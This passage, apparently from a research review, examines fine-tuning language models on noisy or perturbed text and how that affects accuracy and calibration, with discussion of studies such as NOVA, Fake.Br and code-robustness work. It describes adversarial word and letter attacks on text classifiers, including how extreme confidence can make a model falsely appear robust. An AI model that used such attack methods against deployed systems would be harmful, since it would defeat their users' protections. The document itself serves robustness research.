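One likely reason for the collapse is that heavy corruption requires a different method. In a sequence with a constant step, the last two numbers are enough to predict the next, so 18 and 21 give 24. Given "12, 0, 0, 21", the model has to find the two surviving numbers, divide their difference of 9 by the 3 steps between them, and add the result to 21. The simple method still works often enough to be worth keeping when half of the numbers are zeros, but it rarely works when 90% are, and fine-tuning may then overwrite it. By that point, sequences without any zeros have also become unfamiliar input.

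The same paper fine-tuned the general-purpose language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on corrupted questions. The training made the model more robust overall, most clearly at finding answers in a passage and against misspelled, replaced or deleted words. On multiple-choice questions about science and common sense, the gains were smaller and varied with the type of corruption. Irrelevant extra sentences had done little harm before the training, so there was little to improve. No single severity of corruption worked best in every case.

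Garg and Beck discuss the Llama results in terms of robustness and do not quantify the change in clean accuracy. The turning point between 50% and 70% is therefore established only for number sequences. For the larger model, the results support a weaker conclusion: training on corrupted text helps, and the best amount of corruption depends on the task.

There is also reason to expect that the exact percentages won't carry over, because different kinds of text damage can remove very different amounts of information at the same nominal rate. One science question asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands. With half of the text misspelled, it begins "George wnats to wram his hndas quickly by rubbing tehm", which most people can read. With half of it deleted, the entire question is "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?"

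Garg and Beck count both changes as preserving the label because the answer choices are intact in both versions and the official answer is still "dry palms". But nobody could tell from the second version what the question was, so training on it rewards the model for guessing from the choices.

### Perturbed instructions for writing code

Programming tasks leave less room for guessing, because a program that misses one detail of the instructions can fail. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, found a small loss of clean accuracy on these tasks. They fine-tuned five models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming instructions with solutions, and tested one model at two levels of numerical precision. The perturbations changed only the instructions, not the code, and included typos, changes of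 case, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back.

The table shows the percentage of 161 Python tasks that each model solved at the first attempt. The "Ordinary" model is the matched control, fine-tuned on the original instructions. The "Perturbed" model was fine-tuned only on altered instructions, with all the kinds of change mixed together.

| Model | Clean tasks: ordinary | Clean tasks: perturbed | Altered tasks: ordinary | Altered tasks: perturbed |
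|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 21.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| StarCoderBase-3B | 25.3 | 24.3 | 23.6 | 23.8 |
| CodeGen-2B | 13.8 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.4 | 33.0 | 25.4 | 29.3 |
| CodeLlama-7B, 16-bit | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 51.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 42.4 |
| Average | 30.9 | 29.9 | 26.3 | 26.8 |

Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 point across the six versions. That is fewer than two of the 161 tasks, so the individual differences are uncertain, though five of the six versions lost accuracy.

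The paper's main measure overstates the benefit of perturbed fine-tuning. Relative degradation, the share of its clean accuracy that a model loses on altered tasks, fell from 12.8% with ordinary fine-tuning to 8.2% with perturbed fine-tuning. But a model can improve on this measure by getting worse on clean text. A model that goes from 50% on clean tasks and 40% on altered ones to 40% on both cuts its relative degradation from 20% to zero without solving any more tasks. Perturbed fine-tuning raised accuracy on altered tasks by only half a point on average, and StarCoderBase-1B and DeepSeek-Coder did worse on both kinds of task. Most of the gain on altered tasks came from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised average accuracy from 6.2% to 26.3%.

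On these averages, a developer would lose one point on clean instructions and gain half a point on altered ones. Overall accuracy would rise only if more than about two thirds of the instructions were as untidy as the test versions. CodeLlama-7B is the exception, gaining 3.9 points on altered tasks and losing 2.4 on clean ones.

Clean accuracy also depended on the kind of change. For StarCoderBase-1B, training on altered sentences lowered it from 21.3% to 20.7%, while altered characters lowered it to 17.9% and altered words to 17.1%. These results are for one small model, but word substitution had a similar effect in sentiment models. Changed meanings may explain the loss in both cases.

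Altering a programming instruction can change its meaning. One test task asks for a function that checks whether a list contains any two numbers closer together than a given threshold. The altered version asks it to check that any two numbers in the list are closer than the threshold, which could easily be read as every pair. Worked examples still show what the function should do, but a model that read the instruction that way would write the wrong program.

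Liu and colleagues also varied the share of altered examples from 0% to 100%, with three random selections at each intermediate level. Clean accuracy fell by less than five points across that range. They judged 50% to 70% the best balance, because accuracy suffered at 90% and above and the models gained little robustness below 30%. But the trend was uneven and the judgement relies on relative degradation, so the evidence for keeping a good number of clean examples is stronger than the evidence for any particular ratio.

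The amount of data had a larger effect than the share of altered examples. With 60% of examples altered, cutting the training set to a half or a quarter of its size reduced clean accuracy by 15% to 25% on average. Doubling the set left clean accuracy stable and made most of the models more robust, while tripling it brought little further improvement. So a developer who replaces clean examples with noisy ones in a small dataset may lose more accuracy from the missing clean data than from the noise.

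### When noise removes evidence

Among these studies, removing punctuation and capitals caused the clearest loss of clean accuracy. Brom and Weigang fine-tuned Laya to tell fake from real news in Fake.Br, a Portuguese collection that pairs each fake story with a true one on the same topic. The model reached about 98% accuracy. Typos hardly affected it, but a mixture of noise that also stripped punctuation cut its accuracy by 34 to 40 points.

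They then applied each kind of damage separately. Removing punctuation lowered the score by 34.3 points, lowercasing by 0.7, typos by 0.5 and missing accents by 0.4. Fake stories in the collection have more quotation marks, exclamation marks and full stops, and true ones have more commas and hyphens. A simple statistical classifier that used only such surface features, and no words, was right 80.7% of the time.

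To see what the model could learn from the wording alone, Brom and Weigang trained another version on texts without punctuation or capitals.

| Training text | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on text without punctuation or capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 60.6% |
| Without punctuation or capitals | 90.9% | 93.1% |

The second model lost 7.4 points on the original text, probably for two reasons. First, even when the training and test texts matched, accuracy was 5.2 points lower without punctuation and capitals, so those features contributed roughly that much. Second, the model scored 2.2 points lower on the original text than on the text without those features, although the original contains more information. This is presumably because the model had seen no punctuation during fine-tuning.

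Only the second part looks avoidable. A model trained on a mixture of original and stripped texts might learn to use punctuation when it is there and manage without it otherwise. Nobody has tried that on Fake.Br. The stripped model was trained only on stripped texts, so its loss is weak evidence of what would happen if only half of the texts were stripped.

Losing the cue can harm the model or correct it, depending on where the model will be used. If fake-news sites really do use more exclamation marks than newspapers, punctuation is evidence, and a detector that ignores it will make avoidable mistakes. For texts from the same sources as the training data, losing the cue is clearly harmful.

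However, punctuation does not determine whether a story is true. A forger can correct it in minutes, and removing the commas from a true story does not make it false, yet the original model's accuracy on such texts is only about ten percentage points above chance. A test set from the same collection cannot reveal this weakness because it contains the same cue. Testing for it would require news from other publishers, but Brom and Weigang tested only on Fake.Br.

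The second model is 7.4 points worse on original text and 32.5 points better on stripped text, so it makes fewer mistakes overall when more than about 19% of incoming texts lack punctuation and capitals. The original model is probably better for a tool that checks articles taken directly from news sites. For a tool that checks messages people have copied or retyped, the loss on clean text looks more like a correction of the original model's reliance on punctuation and capitals.

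The same change was harmless for voice-assistant requests. Dropping punctuation or swapping neighbouring words altered almost nothing, since the requests were already in lower case and their meaning lay in a few content words. Other tasks can depend on form for good reasons. Capitals distinguish "US" from "us", and a comma can change who is doing what in a sentence. If a trainer removes them for such tasks, the model loses evidence it should have used.

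### How much noise the evidence supports

For classifying short requests, the evidence supports adding ordinary typing noise to about half of the training examples. For sentiment, translation and answering questions from a passage, it supports adding typos to up to 30% of the examples, in about 10% of the words in each. The expected loss of clean accuracy is less than one point and may be zero. With typos in 40% of the examples, the results are nearly as good, except that Llama-2 loses two points in question answering.

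Code generation calls for more caution. Altering every instruction probably lowers clean accuracy by about one point, and the average gain on altered instructions is too small to justify that loss unless most users write untidily. Keeping 30% to 50% of the instructions clean is a reasonable precaution, and so is checking that the altered ones still describe the same program.

No result here supports damaging most of the content of every training example. The studies also provide little evidence about long answers, multi-step reasoning or the strongest current models, since the largest model with a reported clean score had 7 billion parameters.

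Before choosing a kind of noise, a developer can test a model trained on clean text on a noisy version of the test set and see how far accuracy falls. A large drop may mean that the model is fragile or that the noise removed evidence the task needs, and training a second model on the altered text helps to distinguish the two. On Fake.Br, training on stripped text raised accuracy on such text from 60.6% to 93.1%, so most of the evidence was still in the words. If accuracy had stayed near 60%, the noise would have removed what the task needs, and adding it to the training data would mostly have taught the model to guess.

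## How training on perturbed text can make a model underconfident on clean text

Training on perturbed text can lower a model's confidence on clean text without making its answers worse. If the model treats clean and noisy text alike, it learns one level of confidence for both, which is too low for the clean text. A training loss that penalizes sharp outputs also lowers confidence everywhere, including on answers the model almost always gets right.

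Both effects follow from short calculations, but few researchers have tested for them in language models. Image classifiers trained against worst-case changes became less confident on clean images, but text classifiers trained in a similar way stayed overconfident.

### One confidence for clean and noisy text

Suppose a model is right on 96% of clean questions and 86% of noisy ones, and the training data contain equal numbers of each. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, they are effectively one group with an accuracy of 91%. Treating each answer as simply right or wrong, the average loss for a group with accuracy *a* and confidence *c* is

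$$L(c) = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c)$$

This is lowest when *c* equals *a*, so training pulls confidence towards 91%. That is 5 points too low on clean questions and 5 points too high on noisy ones. The ECE on a test set with the same mixture would be zero.

If a share *s* of the examples is noisy, the signed gaps are

$$\text{gap}_{\text{clean}} = -s\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{noisy}}) \qquad\qquad \text{gap}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-s)\,(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{noisy}})$$

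| Share of noisy examples | Confidence on all text | Signed gap, clean | Signed gap, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | −1 | +9 |
| 50% | 91% | −5 | +5 |
| 90% | 87% | −9 | +1 |

Adding noisy examples moves the calibration error from noisy text to clean text, but the gaps between confidence and accuracy on the two kinds of text always differ by 10 points, the difference in accuracy between them.

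The difference in accuracy between clean and noisy text is small for light typing noise. The noise-trained version of Laya that Brom and Weigang tested was right on about 96.7% of clean Portuguese requests and 94.6% of noisy ones. If it gave both kinds of request the same confidence, halfway between those accuracies, it would be about one point underconfident on clean text. Worst-case changes could have a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues' most robust image classifier got 81.7% of clean images right and 50.6% of attacked ones. The halfway confidence would be 66%, more than 15 points too low for clean images. Both underconfidence figures are estimates from accuracy, not measurements of confidence.

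The calculation also assumes that the model makes about as many mistakes in training as in use. A large model can memorise a small training set, including the noisy examples. It then gets nearly everything right during training, and the loss pushes its confidence towards 100% on all text.

### Whether models can tell noisy text from clean

A model that recognises noise could learn a separate confidence for each kind of text. In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) found the information needed to recognise noise inside LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a whole answer over several steps instead of writing from left to right. A simple classifier that read the model's internal states separated clean maths word problems from ones with swapped letters, with a score of at least 0.996, where 1 is perfect.

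Noise cut the model's accuracy from 56.0% to 37.3%, but its mean confidence only fell from 98.8% to 98.2%. The model was therefore overconfident by 43 points on clean problems and 61 on noisy ones.

A consistency loss penalizes any difference between a model's outputs on the clean and noisy versions of a text, so it can force the same confidence on both even when the model can detect the noise. The effect on clean text depends on which output the trainer holds fixed. In the example above, suppose accuracy doesn't change and the model starts calibrated on both kinds of text. Fixing the clean output raises noisy confidence from 86% to 96%, which is 10 points too high, while fixing the noisy output lowers clean confidence from 96% to 86%, which is 10 points too low.

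Yadav and colleagues held the model's output on clean text fixed during training. This recovered much of the accuracy lost to noise on a test of 100 problems, raising it from 37% to 49%, and recovered about 3 points on a larger test. It also copied the model's overconfidence on clean text to noisy text. The consistency loss of Hiremath and Hiremath instead holds the output on perturbed text fixed and adjusts the output on clean text. If a model is less confident on perturbed text, this loss pulls down its confidence on clean text.

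### Penalties that flatten the output

Some training losses also reward the model for spreading its probability evenly over all *K* options. Let *t<sub>k</sub>* be how often option *k* is right for a given kind of input, and let *w* be the weight of the reward for spreading. The average loss is then

$$L = -\sum_{k} t_k \ln p_k \; - \; w \sum_{k} \frac{1}{K} \ln p_k$$

and the probabilities that minimise it are

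$$p_k = \frac{t_k + w/K}{1+w} = (1-\gamma)\,t_k + \frac{\gamma}{K}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{w}{1+w}$$

The output that minimizes this loss is therefore a mixture of the calibrated probabilities and a uniform distribution, with weight γ on the uniform distribution. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for the case where one answer is certainly right.

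With four options and γ = 0.2, a confidence of 95% becomes 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 25% = 81%. If such answers are right 95% of the time, the model is 14 points underconfident on them. The same penalty lowers a confidence of 40% by only 3 points, to 37%. Confidence falls most on clean, easy questions because it starts highest there.

Flattening helps a model that starts out overconfident. If answers given at 95% confidence were right only 81% of the time, the same penalty would calibrate them exactly. *Label smoothing*, an older technique for image classifiers, flattens predictions by mixing each training label with a uniform distribution.

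Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, tested label smoothing on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. It cut ECE from 6.1 to 2.8 points, while accuracy fell only from 79.2% to 78.9%. They then smoothed labels more for images whose classification a small change could flip, and adjusted the amount by comparing confidence with accuracy on held-out images. This reduced ECE to 2.3 points with no loss of accuracy.

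The adjustment matters because a fixed amount of flattening can be too much. Qin and colleagues also tried Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which trains a classifier to be less certain about more heavily perturbed images. It made little difference on the easier CIFAR-10, but on clean CIFAR-100 images it raised ECE from 6.1 to 8.0 points, possibly because the classifier became underconfident.

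### Whether flattening must lower accuracy

Hiremath and Hiremath call their result on this question the "entropy-stability tension". Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. They claim in a lemma that when a model's output is mixed with a uniform distribution, as above, the flatter model reacts less to perturbations but is also less accurate.

Mixing a model's outputs with a uniform distribution makes them more stable between clean and noisy text. Suppose a model assigns the correct one of four options a probability of 95% on clean text and 60% on a noisy copy, with the rest spread evenly over the other options. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs is about 0.097. Mixing both with a uniform distribution at γ = 0.2 lowers the probabilities to 81% and 53% and the divergence to about 0.045. A consistency loss would therefore fall, although the model is no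 better at reading noisy text.

The claim about accuracy does not follow. Mixing with a uniform distribution shrinks the difference between any two options by the same factor:

$$p'_i - p'_j = (1-\gamma)\,(p_i - p_j)$$

As long as γ is below 1, the differences keep their signs, so the top option stays the same. A model that gives its most probable answer therefore answers every question as before, and its accuracy does not change.

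The mistake comes from the lemma's use of "risk", which Hiremath and Hiremath compute from the model's own probabilities rather than from the right answers. If every wrong answer counts as one error, this risk is one minus the model's confidence. In the example it rises from 5% to 19%, so the lemma proves that the model becomes less confident, but not that it becomes less accurate.

Flattening would lower accuracy if the system sampled its answers from the model's probabilities, as chatbots often do when choosing words. A right answer with a probability of 95% before flattening would then come up only 81% of the time. During real training, a penalty can also change the model's top answer, because the same parameters produce all of its outputs. A flatter output doesn't necessarily lead to either effect.

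Hiremath and Hiremath's own results go the other way. Their full training method raised clean accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points on three tasks. But the main text of the paper doesn't name any model or dataset, so its result tables are weak evidence for or against the lemma.

### Confidence after adversarial training

The main evidence that adversarial training lowers confidence on clean inputs comes from image classifiers. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same design. The adversarially trained models were consistently less overconfident, even on clean images, but not always better calibrated on those images.

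That result does not show how many of the models became underconfident. Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as the mean confidence on wrong answers, so any general drop in confidence reduces it, even if confidence was already low. Their ordinary models were also not exact controls, because some of the robust models were trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked.

Robust classifiers were less confident than ordinary ones on clean CIFAR images, but their confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well. When an attacker used the model's gradients to alter the images, only the robust classifiers' confidence remained a reliable sign of mistakes.

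Text classifiers show a different pattern. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify short film reviews. They report accuracy and mean confidence on clean reviews, so we can calculate the signed gap between them.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
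| Ordinary | 88.96% | 97.08% | +8.1 |
| Embedding perturbation | 88.24% | 97.56% | +9.3 |
| Embedding perturbation limited to blends of synonyms | 87.77% | 97.50% | +9.7 |

Adversarial training moved the classifier 1.2 to 1.6 points towards overconfidence. Part of that shift could be chance, because the accuracies varied by 0.3 to 0.7 points, but there is no sign of underconfidence.

Memorisation may explain the difference from image classifiers. A pretrained language model can fit a few thousand reviews almost perfectly, even with perturbed embeddings, so training does little to lower its confidence. Image classifiers under strong attack make many mistakes even on their training data. Raina and colleagues did not test this explanation, and their models are small by current standards.

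### When extreme confidence looks like robustness

Very high or very low confidence can make a model look harder to attack than it is. In most attacks on text, the attacker tries many small edits and keeps those that lower the model's confidence in its answer. If the reported confidence is always close to 100%, or always close to an even split, the attacker can hardly tell which edits are working.

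Raina and colleagues demonstrated this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's output scores *z* by one number *T* before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the order of the options. The researchers gave the ordinary classifier extreme temperatures and attacked it again. The attackers then searched for harmful edits using their own temperature and tried the edited reviews on the unchanged model. The table shows accuracy under two attacks.

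| Version of the classifier | Mean confidence | Word attack | Letter attack | Word attack, attacker's temperature | Letter attack, attacker's temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1% | 17.8% | 20.1% | – | – |
| Confidence raised | 99.98% | 54.4% | 65.6% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Confidence lowered | 50.00% | 21.0% | 32.2% | 17.8% | 22.0% |

All three versions gave the same answer to every clean review, so none was more robust than the others. The overconfident version looked the most robust, but underconfidence also raised apparent accuracy under the letter attack by 12 points. Ordinary calibration on clean reviews was enough to show that the overconfident version's gain was false. To show the same for the underconfident version, the attackers had to search for the temperature that helped them most.

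Training can accidentally create the same illusion of robustness. One adversarial training method scaled its gradients to a standard size, which pushed the model's confidence to almost 100%. Its accuracy under the word attack was 56.5%, but fell to 18.4% once the attackers corrected the temperature. A training method that flattens a model's outputs needs the same check before anyone accepts its lower confidence as a tradeoff for real protection.

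### Training directly against underconfidence

Two recent methods search for perturbations that lower confidence without changing the answer, then train on them with the right label. Both were tested on images.

Cheng and colleagues call their search an inverse adversarial attack. In one example, an invisible change to a photograph of a Samoyed left the classification correct but cut confidence from 40.1% to 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, methods that train classifiers to be less certain about perturbed images were especially vulnerable to such changes. Adding confidence-lowering examples to ordinary adversarial training gave better protection against these changes and equal robustness to attacks that change the answer.

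Those results are preliminary. The paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, and its definition of a signed calibration score contradicts its explanation of the sign. Its results do suggest that such perturbations rarely occur by chance. Random noise made the ordinary classifier more overconfident, and a perturbation that sharply lowered one network's confidence had little effect on another's.

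Martínez-Martínez, Holodnak and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision Model Robustness against Misclassification and Uncertainty Attacks*, ran a broader test on six network designs and seven image datasets. One of their attacks splits the model's confidence between two classes, and the other spreads it over all of them. Ordinary adversarially trained models remained vulnerable to attacks that lower confidence. Training on the new attacks gave the best protection against them on CIFAR-10. It also matched or beat adversarial training against attacks that change the answer, with half as many gradient steps.

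A text version could search for typos that lower the model's confidence but leave its answer correct. This might help people whose spelling is irregular, but the image results don't show that it would work. Because those results concern confidence on altered inputs, they also don't show whether the training would fix underconfidence on clean ones.

### What recalibration can repair

Temperature scaling is also the usual way to correct a model's confidence after training. A developer takes a few hundred labelled examples that the model has not trained on and picks the temperature that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. This doesn't change the model's parameters or its top answers.

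Temperature scaling works well when confidence is wrong in the same direction everywhere. In the flattening example, a temperature of about 0.63 raises a confidence of 81% back to 95%. But the same temperature overcorrects an answer that flattening lowered from 60% to 53%, raising it to 70%, so the fitted temperature has to be a compromise. If the developer knows γ, subtracting γ/*K* from each probability and dividing the result by 1 − γ undoes the mixture exactly.

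Brom and Weigang cite a study in which a single temperature corrected a version of Laya that was underconfident throughout. The correction may not carry over to other data. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) tested that version on 1,065 questions written and labelled by language models. The model was 7 points underconfident on average, but its ECE was 12.4 points, so it must have been overconfident on some questions.

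A single temperature can't correct opposite errors on clean and noisy text. If a model is right 96% of the time on clean text and 86% on noisy text, but gives 91% confidence to every answer and spreads the rest in the same way over the other options, any temperature will change its confidence equally on both. Raising confidence to 96% would fix the error on clean text but leave the model 10 points overconfident on noisy text, while lowering it to 86% would fix the error on noisy text but leave the model 10 points underconfident on clean text.

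Khan and Misri found the same problem across question types in Laya's main English version. The model was 22 points overconfident on questions with twelve options and 5 points underconfident on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled out, giving an overall ECE of 0.073. Using one temperature for all questions raised the ECE to 0.173, because the twelve-option questions needed much lower confidence and the others slightly higher. Using a separate temperature for each type cut it to 0.039.

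Options are easy to count, but using separate temperatures for clean and noisy text requires software that can recognise noise. LLaDA's internal states suggest that this is possible. However, recognising noise only helps to set the average confidence for noisy questions, not to identify which answers are wrong.

Temperature scaling has the same limit. On noisy problems, it cut LLaDA's ECE from 0.610 to 0.133 but made confidence no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 57.5% of the time before and after scaling, compared with 50% by chance. A small classifier that Yadav and colleagues trained on the internal states behind each answer raised this figure to 66.5%.

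Khan and Misri also tested whether a correction fitted on clean text still works when the text changes. They used a table instead of a temperature, replacing each confidence score with the accuracy observed for scores in the same range. They measured calibration by macro-ECE, the average ECE across question types. Of six kinds of alteration, converting the text to upper case did the most harm, cutting the accuracy of Laya's main English version from 68% to 50%. They repeated the test on a version of Laya they had fine-tuned.

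| Text and correction | Macro-ECE, Laya | Macro-ECE, fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean text, no correction | 0.170 | 0.056 |
| Upper case, no correction | 0.260 | 0.202 |
| Upper case, correction fitted on clean text | 0.169 | 0.160 |
| Upper case, correction fitted on upper-case text | 0.116 | 0.091 |

For Laya, the correction fitted on clean text achieved 63% of the improvement from one fitted on upper-case text. For the fine-tuned version, it achieved only 38%, probably because that model was already well calibrated on clean text, so the correction changed little.

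The experiment did not compare models trained with and without noise, so it offers only indirect evidence about robust training. But it shows that a developer should fit the correction on text like what users will write, including typos, and then check the signed gap separately on clean and noisy text.

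## Training models to state lower confidence when their input is unreliable

Most of the models discussed so far choose from a fixed set of answers. Generative models can state their confidence in text, and fine-tuning can teach them to lower it when their source material is unreliable. The main example, NOVA, brought stated confidence closer to accuracy on questions with misleading or useless search results. Of the four models trained with NOVA, three became slightly more accurate and one lost about five points of accuracy.

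Nobody has measured how much this training harms performance when the search results are reliable. Calibration training can lower accuracy even without perturbed text, so a drop in accuracy after robust training may not be due to the perturbations.

### How NOVA works

NOVA is for systems that search a collection of documents and give the model the passages they find along with the question. Liu and colleagues, who developed it, first measured how bad passages affect models not trained with NOVA. With only the correct passage, one 8-billion-parameter model had an average ECE of 0.11 across four question sets. Adding two merely unhelpful passages raised it to between 0.12 and 0.14. Adding two false ones instead raised it to between 0.46 and 0.51, depending on the order of the passages. False passages hardly changed the model's average confidence, so the ECE must have risen mainly because accuracy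 fell.

The training has four steps:

1. **Build the passages.** For each training question, another model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) writes false passages that support a wrong answer, passages on the right topic that don't answer the question, and unrelated passages. Each question then gets three passages. They contain the correct passage and at least one false one, the correct passage and unhelpful ones, or only unhelpful ones.
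2. **Sample responses.** The model that is to be trained writes several responses to each question. In each, it judges the passages, gives an answer and states its confidence. Its instructions are to use the passages if they agree, and to rely on its own knowledge if they contradict each other or don't help.
3. **Filter them.** The developers discard responses that misjudge the passages or do not apply the instructions. From the rest, they keep the response to each question with the lowest Brier score, then balance the three kinds of passage group.
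4. **Fine-tune.** The model trains on the roughly 2,000 examples that remain.

The Brier score is the squared difference between confidence *c* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = (c - o)^2$$

An answer at 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. For a group of answers with accuracy *a*, all given at confidence *c*, the average score is

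$$(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

The Brier score is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. Unlike ECE, it also rewards a model for distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. In the simulation by Xia and colleagues, a rule that gave every answer 50% confidence had a Brier score of 0.25, while a rule with access to each question's difficulty scored 0.17.

NOVA uses the score to choose between responses, which weakens this property. Suppose a model gets a question right 60% of the time, so its calibrated confidence is 60%. A right answer at 60% scores 0.16, while a right answer at 95% and a wrong one at 5% both score 0.0025. The filter therefore selects the lower-scoring responses with extreme confidence, and any calibration has to come from the mix of examples across questions.

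*ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score as the training loss. The loss penalizes the probability the model gives to each confidence figure it could write, depending on whether the answer was right. If a certain kind of answer is right two thirds of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model writes 67%.

### What NOVA gained and lost

The table shows ECE averaged over the four sets of questions. "Labels alone" means fine-tuning on the same inputs, answers and confidence figures, without the written assessment of the passages. The last column compares NOVA with the untrained model, in percentage points.

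| Model | Untrained | Untrained, rules in prompt | Labels alone | NOVA | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 | 0.314 | 0.353 | 0.266 | about −5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 | 0.323 | 0.315 | 0.264 | +1.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 | 0.373 | 0.440 | 0.311 | +1.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 | 0.388 | 0.517 | 0.344 | +1.67 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.350 | 0.406 | 0.296 | about −0.2 |

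NOVA cut the average ECE by about 11 points, while training on labels alone left it unchanged. But about half of NOVA's improvement required no training. Putting the rules in an untrained model's prompt lowered ECE to 0.350, and the NOVA models use the same prompt, so fine-tuning accounts only for the further drop to 0.296.

The accuracy changes also combine the effects of the prompt and the training, because the untrained models in that comparison did not have the rules. Liu and colleagues tested the ECE improvements for statistical significance but not the accuracy changes. One of the four question sets has 150 questions and the others have 800 each. If each set counts equally towards average accuracy, as it does for ECE, nine more correct answers on the small set would raise the average by 1.5 points. The three gains are therefore weak evidence that NOVA improves accuracy. Llama's loss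 is harder to attribute to chance, and it is larger than the three gains combined.

One of Llama's responses shows how the rule about contradictions can lead a model to discard correct evidence. The question was which planet Maggie's alien father in *The Simpsons* comes from. The correct passage gives Rigel VII, and two false ones give Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. The untrained model answered Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence. The trained model identified the contradiction, set all three passages aside and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. That confidence is far more suitable, but the answer is still wrong. Picking one of the three planets at random would have given a one-in-three chance of being right. Liu and colleagues accept this trade-off because they designed the rule to prevent unjustified confidence, not to work out which source is correct.

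The improvement carried over from artificial passages to those found by two real search systems. Average ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.32 with one and from 0.49 to 0.30 with the other. These are large drops, but stated confidence was still about 30 points from accuracy, and all four models were of similar size. Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tested other ways of protecting stated confidence in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* and found common defences against hostile inputs "largely ineffective or counterproductive".

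### Sound passages, misleading passages and typos

For NOVA, a clean input is a question with only correct passages. Liu and colleagues tested untrained models on such inputs but report no results for the trained ones, and none of the three training groups contains only correct passages. Any loss in performance that NOVA causes on clean inputs is therefore unmeasured.

The nearest evidence comes from questions with one useful passage and two unhelpful ones. Liu and colleagues started with the untrained model's responses to all the questions and replaced only its responses to this group with the NOVA-trained model's. Overall ECE fell from 0.366 to 0.346 for Qwen and from 0.411 to 0.377 for Llama. This suggests that NOVA did not make the models badly underconfident when they had a useful passage. However, the ECE covers all the questions, so underconfidence in this group could have offset overconfidence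 elsewhere.

Results with misleading passages are weak evidence about typos, because misleading passages can justify doubt. Someone who reads three equally plausible passages naming three planets, and knows nothing else about the subject, should be about 33% sure of each, so lower confidence is correct. But the typos in "Wich planet is he form?" above one clear passage shouldn't make a reader any less sure of the answer, so lower confidence there is a harmful side effect of training.

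A model that always gives 90% confidence gets a perfect score on Xia and colleagues' test of steady confidence under rewording. Confidence should stay steady when the rewording is harmless, but a model that stayed at 90% after reading contradictory passages would usually be overconfident.

NOVA's rules similarly distinguish between contradictory passages, which should make the model rely on its own knowledge, and irrelevant ones, which should change neither its answer nor its confidence. A typo should be treated like an irrelevant passage, but Liu and colleagues did not test misspelled questions. If a trained model treated bad spelling as a sign of unreliable evidence, it would become underconfident on questions it could answer, much like a classifier that learns a single confidence level for clean and noisy text.

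### Separating two costs

Robust calibration training changes both the training objective and the training text, and either change can lower accuracy. Separating their effects requires four versions of a model with the same amount of training. The table gives hypothetical accuracies on clean test questions.

| Training text | Ordinary training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 88% |
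| Perturbed | 89% | 86% |

Here, calibration training lowers the score by two points even on clean text, and adding perturbations lowers it by another two. Comparing only the 90% model with the 86% one would show a four-point loss, but not how much of it came from each change. Both of NOVA's trained versions learned from noisy passages and confidence labels, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects either.

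Some studies suggest that calibration training without deliberate perturbations need not reduce accuracy. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that lowered stated confidence on wrong answers without making the model's reasoning less accurate. The model's internal states already contained information about whether its answer was right, and the training mainly changed how the late layers turned that information into a written confidence figure. If such training usually works this way, there is little reason to expect it to make answers worse. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, also report better-calibrated stated confidence with no loss of question-answering ability.

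### The calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

Other work has found a conflict between calibration and accuracy. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied models after preference alignment, which trains a model to favour the responses people prefer and often makes it overconfident. They attribute this overconfidence to training the model to strongly favour one response over another, a tendency that carries over to multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the options, not from figures the model wrote.

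Their theory starts from the most accurate model that has an ECE of zero. Call its accuracy *A*\*. A model with accuracy *A* below this threshold is in the *calibratable regime*, where it can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy. A model above it is in the *non-calibratable regime*, where some calibration error must remain. For well-trained models, the theory gives these bounds:

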